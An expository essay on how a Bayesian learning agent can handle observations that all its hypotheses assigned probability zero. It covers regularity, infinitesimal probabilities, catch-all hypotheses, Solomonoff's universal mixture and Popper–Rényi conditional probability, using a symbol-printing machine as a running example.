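# How a Learning Agent Should Treat Observations Its Hypotheses Rule Out

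## What goes wrong when an observation had probability zero

Bayesian learning is a method for revising beliefs using evidence. A learner starts with a set of hypotheses about what it will observe, assigns each a probability, and after every observation shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predicted it best. Statisticians use the method to fit models to data, many philosophers regard it as a theory of rational belief, and artificial intelligence researchers use it to define idealised agents that act as well as predict. The method fails when a learner observes something that all its hypotheses had ruled out, because the rule for revising beliefs then requires dividing by zero.

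### Conditioning and the ratio formula

For such an agent, a hypothesis is a rule that gives probabilities to what the agent will observe, possibly depending on what the agent does. The prior of a hypothesis is the probability the agent gives it before seeing any evidence. The agent makes predictions by averaging the predictions of its hypotheses, weighting each by its prior. This weighted average is called the mixture.

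Take a machine that prints one symbol at a time, either A, B or C, and an agent with two hypotheses about it:

| | Prior | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| H2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Mixture | | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0 |

The mixture's 0.74 for A is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5. When a symbol appears, the agent revises its probabilities by the ratio formula, in which P(E|F) stands for the probability of E given F:

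P(E|F) = P(E and F) / P(F), provided that P(F) is above zero.

This way of updating is called conditioning. The agent first discards all the probability inconsistent with what it observed. It then renormalises, which means dividing the remaining probabilities by their total so that they sum to one again. Suppose the machine prints B. H1 is left with 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and H2 with 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20, for a total of 0.26. Dividing by 0.26 gives H1 a probability of about 0.23 and H2 about 0.77.

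The philosopher Earman, in *Believing the Unbelievable*, cites a uniqueness result for this rule: conditioning on F yields the only probability function that gives every possibility inside F its old probability divided by P(F). The odds between those possibilities therefore stay the same. If the agent thought one of them was three times as likely as another before learning F, it still does afterward.

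If H1 instead gives A probability 1 and the machine prints B, H1 becomes a refuted hypothesis, one that gave probability zero to something the agent then observed. The agent can still update. H1 keeps 0.6 × 0 = 0, H2 keeps 0.2, and dividing by the total of 0.2 gives H2 probability 1. The agent then predicts A and B at even odds. Most Bayesian learning also shifts weight from hypotheses that predicted badly to those that predicted better, but without reducing any of them to zero.

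With the original H1, if the first symbol is C, the weight of H1 becomes 0.6 × 0 and the weight of H2 becomes 0.4 × 0. The total is zero, so the new probability of H1 is 0/0. An anomaly is an observation to which every hypothesis the agent holds gave probability zero. Formal definitions of Bayesian agents usually exclude anomalies by adding a condition. The update rule in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), for instance, divides by the probability that the mixture gave to the agent's history so far, and applies only when that probability is positive.

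*You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Myrvold, 2014) shows why 0/0 has no correct value here. Multiplying out the ratio formula gives P(E and F) = P(E|F) × P(F). If P(F) is zero, both sides are zero whatever number stands in for P(E|F). After C, the agent could give H1 a probability of 0.01 or 0.99, and neither would conflict with anything it believed before. The uniqueness result does not settle the choice either, because the old odds between possibilities inside C are zero to zero, so there are no odds to preserve.

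An agent can also run into a zero later even if its prior had none. After conditioning on the first symbol being B, it gives probability zero to that symbol having been A. If it then inspects the machine's paper log and finds an A there, it has the same problem as it did with C. Earman insists that this problem does arise, since agents "can and do learn facts to which they initially assign zero credence".

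### Three kinds of zero

The symbol C is the clearest case. It was on the agent's finite list of outcomes, but every hypothesis gave it probability zero. Saad (2026), in *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs*, says that for discrete outcomes, conditioning on an event of probability zero is undefined "without controversy".

Observations of continuous quantities are different because they normally have probability zero. Earman's example is an infinitely sharp dart thrown at a board shaped like the interval from 0 to 1. The dart can hit only one point, so at most n points can each have a probability of 1/n or more, since otherwise the total would exceed one. Taking n = 1, 2, 3 and so on therefore lists every point with positive probability, which means there are only countably many. The interval has uncountably many points, so all but a countable number have probability zero, and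 the dart still lands on one of them. An agent that treated every such observation as an anomaly could never learn from measurements of continuous quantities such as temperature.

Statisticians avoid this problem by using densities. They condition on the variable rather than on the single event that it took a certain value, as Yan, Mills and colleagues (2026) explain in *A note on conditional densities, Bayes' rule, and recent criticisms*. This gives one answer for each value the variable might take, and the agent uses the answer for the value it observed. In their example, buses arrive at an unknown rate, the agent's prior for the rate is a Gamma(2, 2) distribution with a mean of one per minute, and the wait for a bus is exponential at that rate. After a wait of y minutes, the distribution for the rate is Gamma(3, 2 + y). A wait of exactly five minutes had probability zero, but observing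 it still lowers the mean from 1 to 3/7, as one would expect after a long wait.

However, the method works only if we specify which variable the agent measured. Myrvold supposes that someone picks a point at random on the Earth's surface, and asks how likely it is to be closer to the equator than to a pole, given that it lies on the great circle through Greenwich and the poles. Half the length of that circle is closer to the equator, which suggests 1/2. But every point lies on some meridian, and about 71 per cent of the Earth's surface is closer to the equator, which suggests 0.71. Both answers are defensible. An agent that measured the point's longitude should say 0.71, and one that measured its distance from the plane of the circle should say 1/2. This puzzle, the Borel–Kolmogorov paradox, led Kolmogorov to call conditional probability on an isolated hypothesis of probability zero "inadmissible"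 (quoted in Saad).

Software can also fail on an observation whose zero probability should be harmless. Saad considers a program that draws X from a normal distribution and observes that X squared equals 4. By symmetry, X should then be 2 or −2, with probability 1/2 each. Some standard systems draw values of X from the prior and weight each by the probability that its square is exactly 4. Every sample gets weight zero, and the program fails without a warning.

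The agent can tell ordinary continuous data from a real anomaly by checking the probability it had assigned to small intervals around the reading. If every interval, however narrow, had positive probability, the agent can carry on using densities. If some interval around the reading had probability zero, as it would for a wait of minus two minutes, the agent is in the same position as with C.

An agent can also encounter an observation that is missing from its outcome space, the list of things it treats as possible observations. Suppose the outcome space contains A, B and C, and the machine prints a small drawing of an umbrella. The agent never gave the umbrella any probability, not even zero. Hájek (2003), in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, distinguishes these two cases and uses the term "probability gap" for a proposition that has no probability value. One of his examples is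 a person who has never considered the proposition. Unlike a probability of zero, a gap leaves the ratio formula without two numbers to divide.

Philosophers call gaps of this kind limited awareness, the subject of Steele and Stefánsson's book *Beyond Uncertainty*. Their *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* points out that conditioning covers learning that a proposition the agent had already considered is true, and asks whether its conservative spirit can extend to propositions the agent had never thought of. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, holds that orthodox Bayesianism has no answer, since it treats all learning as updating prior beliefs. Under a partial proposal called Reverse Bayesianism, the agent preserves the ratios between its old probabilities, so A and B would stay at 74 to 26 while it made room for the umbrella. The ratios do not determine how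 much probability the umbrella should get, and Roussos reports counterexamples by Mahtani to the rule itself. A designer can avoid part of this problem by adding an outcome labelled "anything else", but if every hypothesis gives that outcome probability zero, the umbrella becomes an anomaly of the same kind as C.

### Why an agent cannot assume that the truth is on its list

Some agents never meet an anomaly. Suppose that one of the agent's hypotheses, call it μ, is true, and that its prior w(μ) is above zero. The mixture is a sum of terms none of which is negative, and w(μ) × μ(x) is one of them, so for any sequence of discrete observations x

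P(x) ≥ w(μ) × μ(x).

Anything the world can produce has positive probability under μ, and therefore under the mixture, so dividing by its mixture probability is always defined.

The key assumption is realizability, which means that the true environment is among the agent's hypotheses. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes this as a common assumption in Bayesian settings and notes that game theorists say a prior that satisfies it has a "grain of truth". *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) recounts that, with a grain of truth, a Bayesian agent's predictions converge to the true distribution even where the future does not resemble the past.

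By the same inequality, an agent that observes an anomaly learns that realizability was false. This holds even if a broken sensor caused the anomaly, because the hypotheses concern what the agent observes, and neither H1 nor H2 allowed for misreadings.

Realizability can also fail without the agent ever seeing an observation it gave probability zero. Demski and Garrabrant compare hypotheses to experts whom the agent trusts in proportion to their probability. If the agent's loss on each observation is the logarithm of one over the probability it gave that observation, its total loss exceeds that of any expert h by at most the logarithm of one over h's prior. For H2, with a prior of 0.4, that is about 1.3 bits. The bound holds even if no expert is right, but it only limits how much worse the agent predicts than the experts. Without realizability, the agent's probabilities may oscillate forever,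 and its estimates of averages and hidden causes may be badly wrong. When C appears, the agent and both experts have infinite loss, so the comparison is uninformative.

An agent can choose bad actions even if its hypotheses never assign probability zero to what it observes. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes an agent whose hypotheses all treat observations as random draws that depend only on the current action. The agent takes the worse of two actions as long as the observations alternate perfectly between two values, and switches permanently to the better action once the pattern breaks. Under every hypothesis the pattern soon breaks, so this policy scores well on all of them. But if the observations always alternate, the agent takes the worse action forever.

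Demski and Garrabrant argue that an agent inside its world cannot rely on its designer to make the list of hypotheses long enough to be safe. The agent is smaller than its environment, so it has no room for an exact model of it. An exact model would also have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, the mathematician Vanessa Kosoy gave two further versions of the argument. The first is that an agent that received a prediction of its own behaviour might do the opposite. The second is that an agent has to do computations with all of its hypotheses, which makes it more complex than any of them, so none of them can fully describe it.

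The problem is worse when the environment contains other agents. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, consider two players, each of whom assumes that the other's strategy lies in some class. A strategy that does well against everything in the class may itself lie outside it, in which case at least one player faces an opponent that player has ruled out. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by building idealised agents that have a grain of truth, meaning that they give the true universe nonzero probability, over a class that includes every computable universe. Their construction uses reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs which may consult the same device, and that answer at random where a definite answer would produce a contradiction. Kosoy and Pathak still count the general problem as open. Agents of this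 kind also have resources that no physical machine has, so they offer little reassurance to someone designing a real one.

Given these arguments, a designer who leaves zeros in the hypotheses cannot appeal to realizability to show that those zeros will never matter. A given agent may still never meet an anomaly, because an agent whose hypotheses are all false can give every outcome nonzero probability and so never divide by zero.

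### Ignoring an anomaly and exploiting a contradiction

Return to the machine, which has just printed C, and suppose there are two possible causes. One is a sensor fault: the machine printed an ordinary symbol and the agent's camera misread it. The other is a new regime: the machine has begun to follow rules that neither H1 nor H2 describes. The agent can CHECK, stopping to inspect the machine, which pays 0.6 for certain. Or it can CONTINUE to rely on its old hypotheses, which pays 0.9 under a fault and 0.1 under a new regime. If the probability of a fault is p, the expected payoff of CONTINUE is

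0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) = 0.1 + 0.8p,

which exceeds 0.6 only if p is above 0.625. The agent needs a value for p, and conditioning offers it 0/0.

An agent ignores an anomaly if it then predicts or acts as if the anomaly had not happened, or if it becomes indifferent between all actions. The first can happen when the code skips any update whose denominator is zero. The agent then keeps its weights of 0.6 and 0.4, predicts A with probability 0.74 and chooses CONTINUE, just as it would if it were sure of a fault. That may be the right choice, since sensors do fail, but the agent would make the same choice after a hundred Cs in a row. By contrast, an agent that looked at the evidence about its camera, settled on p = 0.8 and continued would not have ignored the anomaly.

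An agent becomes indifferent between its actions when it discards the probability on hypotheses that the observation rules out but never renormalises. H1 and H2 then both have weight zero. The agent values an action by adding up its payoffs under each hypothesis, multiplied by the weights, so CHECK and CONTINUE are both worth 0 and its choice depends only on how it breaks ties.

Exploiting a contradiction is a planning error that can occur before the agent observes anything unexpected. An agent makes this error if it chooses an action because its model gives a high value to outcomes that the model rules out. Suppose the machine also has a lever, and every hypothesis implies that pulling it produces an A, worth 0.5. The program must also store a value for the case in which the lever produces something else, say 1,000. Under ordinary expected value this does no harm, because 0 × 1,000 is 0.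 But if a repair to the division by zero gives the excluded case a probability of 0.001, the lever's expected value becomes 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 1,000, or about 1.5. That is more than the 0.6 from CHECK, so the agent pulls the lever for the sake of an outcome that all its hypotheses exclude. Agents that reason by logical proof can make a similar error, since, as Demski and Garrabrant note, false propositions imply everything, and that includes the proposition that an action has a large payoff.

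An agent may seek out a contradiction to learn from it rather than exploit it. Kosoy and Pathak study bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of many options, or "arms", and sees an outcome. Their introductory algorithm keeps a running guess, for each arm, about which average outcomes are possible. Early on, the guess may leave some arm with no possible average. The algorithm then deliberately plays that arm for a block of n rounds and widens the guess to include the average it finds. Because the old guess had excluded every average for that arm, each completed block on such an arm forces a revision, and Kosoy and Pathak prove that the number of revisions grows no faster than the logarithm of n. The algorithm's preference for impossible arms therefore fades as it learns. The agent at the lever also seeks out what its model rules out, but its stored value stays at 1,000, so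 it will keep pulling the lever unless something revises its model or that value.

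## Giving every possibility some probability

An agent can avoid dividing by zero by never giving probability zero to anything possible. Philosophers call this requirement regularity. H1 and H2 violate it because both give probability zero to C, which is on the agent's list of possible outcomes. Rudolf Carnap studied regular probability functions in the mid-twentieth century. According to *Three characterizations of strict coherence on infinite-valued events* (2021), his work prompted interest in strict coherence, a matching condition on bets. John Kemeny and Abner Shimony both defended that condition in 1955. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms took up regularity in 1980.

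### The case for regularity

Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, sets out two arguments that Lewis gave for regularity. The first is that an agent with no evidence should be able to learn anything possible, which the ratio formula permits only if every possible proposition has a positive probability. The second is that an agent without regularity would "stubbornly refuse to believe some propositions no matter what the evidence". For example, if the agent gives a prior of zero to the hypothesis that the machine always prints B, its probability stays at zero even after a million Bs in a row, because the ratio formula multiplies by the prior each time.

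Easwaran rejects both arguments because both assume that the ratio formula is the only account of conditional probability, whereas an agent that takes conditional probabilities as basic can condition on an event of probability zero. Lewis's arguments still establish that an agent needs some way to update on every possible observation, and regularity is one way to provide it.

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the popular form of the view in the essay *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities*, where he measures belief in log odds. The log odds of a claim are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that it is true to the probability that it is false, expressed here in decibels. A probability of 0.0001 is about −40 decibels. Evidence that is a hundred times more likely if the claim is true than if it is false adds 20 decibels, which raises the probability to about 0.01. A probability of zero is minus infinity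 decibels, so only infinitely strong evidence can take an agent there. If H1 gives B probability zero, a single B is infinitely strong evidence against H1 and sends it to minus infinity. To keep every hypothesis above zero, an agent therefore needs both nonzero priors and hypotheses that give every possible observation a nonzero probability.

Kemeny and Shimony based their argument on betting. Bruno de Finetti had treated an agent's probability for an event as the price at which it would buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event occurs. An agent whose prices break the rules of probability will accept a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. Strict coherence also requires the agent to refuse any set of bets that might lose and cannot win. An agent that gives C probability zero violates this requirement, because its price for a ticket on C is 0 and it therefore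 regards giving the ticket away as fair. It then pays 1 if the machine prints C and gains nothing if the machine prints A or B.

Earman finds this weaker than the ordinary Dutch book argument. The victim of a Dutch book is certain to lose, whereas the agent that gives away the ticket loses only in a case to which it gives no probability, so by its own estimate its expected loss is zero. Easwaran thinks this reply concedes too much, since the agent still accepts a risk for no possible gain. Easwaran suggests instead that an agent's probability determines whether it trades only when the price is above or below that probability. When the two are equal, the agent can see from its list of outcomes that giving the ticket away can only lose, and keep it. The ordinary Dutch book argument still works after this change, because one can move every price slightly and still leave the agent with a certain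 loss. *Desirability and the birth of incomplete preferences* (2015) reaches a similar position by starting from the set of gambles that an agent finds desirable. That set always includes gambles that can win and cannot lose, even if some events have probability zero.

Earman's reply will not reassure the agent's designer. A designer who cannot show that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses has good reason to doubt the zero probabilities the agent assigns, and so to worry about the ticket.

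### More possibilities than numbers

Regularity is impossible with real-valued probabilities when there are uncountably many mutually exclusive possibilities. The counting argument about the dart applies to any such collection, so only countably many of the possibilities can have positive probability. Easwaran adds the example of a fair coin tossed forever. The probability that every toss lands heads is at most 1/2ⁿ for every n, so it must be zero, even though this sequence seems as possible as any other.

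For the printing machine, this rules out a regular prior over endless printouts. An agent can still have a regular prior over the printouts it could have seen by any given time, because these are finite strings and there are only countably many of them. For example, a prior that gives each string of n symbols a probability of 1/3ⁿ has no zeros. Pruss (2021), in *A Classical Way Forward for the Regularity and Normalization Problems*, defends a similar compromise, in which we keep ordinary probabilities and, for the cases that come up in science, choose a measure that preserves "enough" regularity.

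Lewis and Skyrms wanted regularity without exceptions, and proposed to get it with infinitesimals, numbers above zero but smaller than 1/n for every positive integer n. The logician Abraham Robinson had shown how to add such numbers to the real numbers while keeping the ordinary rules of arithmetic, in enlarged systems called hyperreal fields. *Popper Functions, Lexicographical Probability, and Non-Archimedean Probability* (Brickhill and Horsten, 2018) describes one way to build infinitesimal probabilities. The method calculates the fraction of outcomes that belong to an event in every finite sample of the outcome space, then uses a special kind of limit to combine these fractions into one number. Any single outcome makes up 1/k of a sample of k outcomes that includes it, and the limit treats it as included in almost every sample, so its probability is positive but smaller than any ordinary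 positive fraction.

Pruss proved that no single hyperreal field is large enough for every case. Under regularity, adding a possible outcome to an event must raise the event's probability. With three symbols, the impossible event, "A", "A or B" and "A, B or C" therefore need four different probabilities. Hofweber (2014), in *Cardinality Arguments Against Regular Probability Measures*, gives the general argument. It starts with a hyperreal field of any infinite size and a larger outcome space. The outcomes are well-ordered, meaning that every collection of them has a first member. Each outcome has a corresponding event, which is that one of its predecessors occurs. Each of these events contains all the earlier ones and at least one more outcome, so they all need different probabilities, but there are more events than numbers in the field. The ordering relies on the axiom of choice, but Pruss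 (2012), in *cardinality and bayesian regularity*, also reports a version that doesn't need it.

Hofweber accepts the theorem but denies that it defeats regularity. Pruss fixes the numbers first and then finds an outcome space too large for them, but we can choose the numbers after looking at the outcome space. We already do this with sizes, using natural numbers for finite collections and other numbers for infinite ones. For every outcome space there is a hyperreal field that allows a regular measure, and that measure can be chosen to stay within an infinitesimal of any given real-valued one. This seems a good answer for a single agent, which has only one outcome space. But the results assume only that probabilities add up over finitely many events, and mathematicians have not agreed on how infinite sums of hyperreal probabilities should work.

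Easwaran objects that hyperreals draw distinctions that no agent's beliefs contain. In an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson, coin A is tossed once a second starting now, and coin B is tossed once a second starting one second later. All heads on A should be as likely as all heads on B, since the starting time makes no difference. All heads on B should be as likely as all heads on A from its second toss onward, since those tosses happen at the same moments. But all heads on A from its second toss onward is twice as likely as all heads on A, which also requires the first toss to land heads. The probability of all heads on A therefore equals twice itself, so it must be zero. Keeping it infinitesimal requires giving different probabilities to events that look exactly alike, a drawback that Parker presses in the debate surveyed by *History of Archimedean and non-Archimedean approaches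 to uniform processes* (2025).

Easwaran also asks what could make an agent's probability one infinitesimal rather than another. If physical quantities have real values and beliefs depend on physical facts, some function must turn real numbers into hyperreal probabilities. Without the axiom of choice, standard set theory cannot prove that such a function exists, and Easwaran doubts that the link between physical facts and beliefs is that complicated. One can reject these premises about physics and the mind. The same survey includes Pruss's complaint that infinitesimal probabilities carry more information than any plausible constraints determine. This complaint matters more for the agent at the machine, because its conclusions depend on that extra information when it conditions on an event of infinitesimal probability.

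### Keeping zeros out while learning

Even a regular prior does not stay regular, because conditioning on a B leaves no probability for an A, as in the paper log example. Earman concludes that regularity cannot be a general requirement of rationality. A defender could require regularity only at the start and restore it after every update, but would then have to say which of the many regular functions to choose. Easwaran's version avoids the objection by counting as possible only what the agent has not yet ruled out. This makes the new zeros permissible, but it does not help the agent when it finds the A.

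Richard Jeffrey proposed an update rule for evidence that leaves some doubt. The agent divides the possibilities into exclusive cases F₁, F₂ and so on. Experience gives each case a new probability, and the agent then calculates

P_new(E) = P(E|F₁) × P_new(F₁) + P(E|F₂) × P_new(F₂) + …

The conditional probabilities keep their old values. Suppose a blurred picture of the first symbol leads the agent to give B a probability of 0.95 and A 0.05. H1 had a probability of about 0.23 given B and 0.73 given A, so it now gets 0.95 × 0.23 + 0.05 × 0.73, or about 0.26. If the agent then learns for certain from the log that the symbol was an A, it can condition as usual, and H1 moves to 0.73, the same probability it would have had if the agent had seen a clear A at the start.

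Jeffrey conditioning preserves regularity, but it cannot raise a probability from zero. If C started at zero and the blurred picture leads the agent to give it 0.3, the formula needs P(E|C), which is 0/0. Leaving that term out gives C a new probability of zero, which contradicts the 0.3. Regularity also requires that the agent never become certain of anything. Earman caricatures the resulting advice as looking at things only "by dim, flickering candle light", and argues that a theory should allow for uncertain learning but that requiring it looks self-serving. The requirement is especially awkward for a software agent. Its camera may leave it unsure what the machine printed, but the camera still delivers one definite image file, and hypotheses about the agent's observations have to give that file some probability.

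### The ratio of two negligible numbers

A designer can make an agent regular by setting a floor, a minimum probability that every hypothesis must give to every symbol. Suppose the floor is one in a million, taken from A and B in amounts too small to matter. When the machine prints C, H1's weight falls from 0.6 to 0.6 millionths, and H2's falls from 0.4 to 0.4 millionths. Renormalising restores the weights to 0.6 and 0.4, so the agent still predicts A with probability 0.74 and C with probability one in a million. The floor prevents division by zero, but the agent learns nothing from the C, and would learn nothing from a hundred more.

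Now suppose H2 gives C a probability of six in a million, while H1 still gives it one in a million. After one C, the weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 millionths for H1 and 0.4 × 6 = 2.4 millionths for H2, so their probabilities become 0.2 and 0.8. The probability of A falls to 0.58. A second C would raise H2 to 0.96 and leave H1, which the agent originally favoured, with only 0.04, even though H2 also treats C as nearly impossible.

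Only the ratio between the two small probabilities matters. One and six chances in a billion would give the same result, as would an infinitesimal and six times that infinitesimal. The agent could not easily have learned this ratio from experience, because it takes about a million symbols to distinguish a rate of one in a million from six in a million. So a designer who sets probability floors only to keep the program from crashing also determines what the agent will conclude from an anomaly.

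Floors can also make an agent exploit contradictions, as the repair with a probability of 0.001 did at the lever. Even after a thousand pulls that all give A, the lever's value stays at about 1.5, because all the hypotheses share the same floor. With a floor below about one in ten thousand, CHECK would be worth more than the lever, but a larger stored value would reverse this. An infinitesimal floor does better here, because 1,000 times an infinitesimal is still infinitesimal.

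### Adding a catch-all hypothesis

The designer can leave H1 and H2 unchanged and add a catch-all, a hypothesis that stands for everything the others leave out. Yudkowsky, who notes that a die might land on its edge, considers a "magical symbol" for all the possibilities nobody has thought of, but would prefer a theory without one. A catch-all needs definite predictions to be useful in conditioning. Suppose it has a prior of 0.001 and gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each. H1 and H2 share the remaining 0.999 in their old proportions and still give C a probability of zero. At first the catch-all makes almost no difference, and the agent still predicts A with a probability of about 0.74. After a C, the weights of H1 and H2 fall to zero, while the catch-all has a weight of 0.001 × 1/3. Renormalising gives the catch-all a posterior of 1, so the agent now predicts each symbol with a probability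 of 1/3.

This agent notices the anomaly but overreacts. Even if the camera only misread one symbol and the machine is still printing As and Bs at the old rates, the agent will keep predicting 1/3 for each symbol, because the probabilities of H1 and H2 will stay at zero. Giving the catch-all a smaller prior would not have helped, since even one that started at one in a trillion would have ended up with all the probability. A catch-all that learns would be better. Suppose it adds one to the count of each symbol so far and predicts in proportion to the results. After 74 As, 26 Bs and one C, it would give C a probability of 2/104 and A a probability of 75/104, or about 0.72. The agent could then make reasonable predictions until someone adds new hypotheses.

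Floors and a catch-all work better together, provided that each small number represents a specific possibility. Suppose tests show that the camera misreads one symbol in a thousand as a C. The designer uses that rate as the floor for H1 and H2, and lets the original catch-all, with its fixed predictions of 1/3, represent a new regime. After one C, H1 and H2 have a combined weight of 0.999 × 0.001, about three times the catch-all's 0.001 × 1/3. The probability of a fault is then about 0.75, which makes CONTINUE worth 0.70 against 0.6 for CHECK, so the agent continues. After a second C in a row, the combined weight of H1 and H2 is about 1 in a million, and the catch-all's is about 111 in a million. The probability of a fault drops below 0.01, so the agent checks. The decision still depends on the ratio of two small numbers, and although the designer measured the misread rate, the prior for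 a new regime remains a guess.

A catch-all also behaves differently from a floor in the lever example. Suppose H1 and H2 are certain that the lever produces an A, while the catch-all gives each symbol probability 1/3. The lever is then worth about 1.17, and an agent that considers only the immediate reward of each pull will pull it. But every A cuts the catch-all's weight to about a third of what it was. After two pulls the lever is worth 0.57, less than CHECK, so the agent stops. If the stored value were a million, the agent would stop after nine pulls.

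### Solomonoff's universal mixture

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a much larger set of hypotheses, one that includes every rule a computer program can express. *Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) describes the simplest version, in which each hypothesis is a program that calculates the probability of any string of symbols. There are only countably many programs, so every hypothesis can have a positive weight. Solomonoff gave the shortest programs the most weight.

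For any endless sequence that a program could print, such as A and B alternating a thousand times and then C forever, the mixture contains a hypothesis that gives the sequence probability 1. If that hypothesis has weight w, the mixture gives every opening stretch of the sequence a probability of at least w. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows that this also limits the mixture's errors. If the error at each step is 1 minus the mixture's probability for the correct symbol, the errors over the whole sequence add up to at most ln(1/w), which is about 13.8 for a weight of one in a million.

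Every finite string of As, Bs and Cs is the beginning of some computable sequence, so the mixture gives none of them probability zero. Observations can still refute individual hypotheses, but Sterkenburg notes that they can never refute all of them.

The mixture also deals with hypotheses that would otherwise have a prior of zero. Suppose an agent spreads its prior smoothly over every rate between 0 and 1 at which the machine might print A. A rate of exactly 1 then has probability zero, and no run of As can confirm that the machine always prints A. Rathmanner and Hutter explain in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) that the universal prior gives positive weight to every computable rate, including 1. It cannot do this for every real number, because there are uncountably many.

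When C appears after a long run of As and Bs, some programs in the mixture treat it as a single glitch, and in others the rules have changed. The relative weights of these programs depend partly on their lengths, which depend on the programming language, so the designer's choices still influence the agent's first reaction. But unlike hypotheses with fixed floors, the mixture contains programs that predict more Cs, and later symbols can shift weight to them.

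Solomonoff's set leaves out sequences that no program could generate, even one that makes random choices. The mixture gives their finite beginnings a positive probability, but it is no longer guaranteed to learn to predict them. Sterkenburg observes that regarding the set as truly universal means assuming that nature is computable, which is hard to assess. The set also leaves out symbols outside the alphabet, so the drawing of an umbrella would still have no probability.

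The mixture is also impossible to compute. Sterkenburg gives a short proof, based on an argument by Hilary Putnam, that no program can learn every computable pattern. For any program that predicts the next symbol, there is a sequence in which the next symbol is always the one the program considers least likely. This sequence is computable, but with three possible symbols the program never gives the correct one a probability above 1/3. A program can still avoid zeros, as the prior that gives every sequence of n symbols a probability of 1/3ⁿ does, but that prior learns nothing. Programs can also approximate Solomonoff's mixture, but *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that the approximations lose the guarantee of eventually predicting every computable pattern. Leonid Levin's version of the theory allows approximation from below, but its probabilities can total less than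 one.

An agent that plans with such a mixture can also face an environment outside its hypotheses. Hutter's idealised agent AIXI plans this way over environments that programs can approximate from below. Meulemans and colleagues note that programs cannot approximate AIXI itself from below, so its hypotheses leave out worlds that contain another AIXI.

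## Taking conditional probability as basic: Popper and Rényi

The division by zero arises because the ratio formula defines conditional probabilities using unconditional ones. An agent can avoid this division by storing conditional probabilities directly and treating unconditional probabilities as a special case of conditional ones. The agent can then give C a probability of zero and still have a definite view of what to expect if C appears.

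Halpern (2018), in *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability*, traces the idea of taking conditional probability as basic to John Maynard Keynes in 1921 and credits Karl Popper and Bruno de Finetti with the first formal versions, in the 1930s. Alfréd Rényi published axioms for it in 1955. Some of its supporters argue that all probability is conditional, because every judgement relies on background information. Makinson (2011), in *Conditional Probability in the Light of Qualitative Belief Change*, finds this argument weak, because conditional probabilities also rely on a background, the set of possibilities the agent started with. Adding another input to the function to represent that set would raise the same question again. Makinson prefers the practical reason that we sometimes need to condition on propositions that had probability zero.

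### The axioms of a full conditional probability

A full conditional probability gives a number P(E|G) to every event E and every possible event G, where a possible event is one that contains at least one outcome. Earman lists three axioms:

1. For each possible G, the numbers P(E|G) form a probability distribution.
2. P(G|G) = 1.
3. P(E|G) = P(E|F) × P(F|G) whenever E lies within F, F lies within G, and F is possible.

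The first axiom means that the agent's probabilities obey the ordinary rules whatever it supposes. For example, if a sensor fault and a new regime are the only two causes, their probabilities given C must sum to one. The second axiom means that the agent is certain of whatever it conditions on.

The third axiom, the chain rule, sets P(E|G) equal to P(E|F) times P(F|G). If P(F|G) is above zero, we can divide both sides by it and recover the ratio formula. An agent with a full conditional probability therefore updates on a B exactly as before, and H1 still gets a probability of about 0.23. If P(F|G) is zero, the chain rule does not determine P(E|F).

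The chain rule still connects the probabilities within F. Suppose that, given C, the agent assigns probability 0.75 to a sensor fault, made up of 0.60 for a dirty lens and 0.15 for a broken chip. Taking E as the dirty lens, F as the fault and G as C, the chain rule becomes 0.60 = P(dirty lens|fault) × 0.75. The agent must therefore give the dirty lens a probability of 0.8 if it learns there was a fault. Although all of these events had probability zero before the agent observed C, it can't choose their conditional probabilities independently.

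Krauss in 1968 and Dubins in 1975 proved that an agent with ordinary probabilities can always keep them and add the missing conditional ones, if probabilities only have to add up over finitely many events. Earman knew of no proof for countably additive probabilities, which must also add up over infinite sequences of events.

### Popper's contradictions and Rényi's infinite totals

A Popper function is more general than a full conditional probability, because it need not give a proper distribution for every possible condition. Popper worked with propositions instead of sets of outcomes and wanted each to have a probability given every proposition, including contradictions. His axioms imply that every proposition has probability 1 given a contradiction, as Whiting (2014) shows in *Applying Popper's Probability*. Given "a and not a", both a and its negation have probability 1, so their probabilities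 sum to 2. The ordinary rule for negations requires a sum of 1, so Popper's axioms suspend it for such conditions. Koons (2025) states in *Popper Functions* that either the probabilities of A and not-A given B sum to 1, or every proposition has probability 1 given B.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen called a condition normal if it leads to a proper distribution and abnormal if it gives everything probability 1. Contradictions are always abnormal. An agent that has observed C needs to know whether C is normal, since C is not a contradiction but did have probability zero. Makinson compares four systems that treat such conditions differently:

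| System | Given a consistent condition that had probability zero |
|---|---|
| Carnap | No such condition exists, because of regularity |
| Unit | Everything has probability 1 |
| Popper | Either a proper distribution or probability 1 for everything |
| Hosiasson-Lindenbaum | Always a proper distribution |

The Unit system is useless for planning because the agent's choice depends on how finely the designer divides the causes. After a C, the system gives a fault and a new regime probability 1 each. If the agent adds up its payoffs over these two causes, CHECK gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and CONTINUE gets 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0, so the agent chooses CHECK. If the designer then splits the fault into a dirty lens and a broken chip, each of these also has probability 1. CHECK now gets 1.8 and CONTINUE gets 1.9, so the agent chooses CONTINUE.

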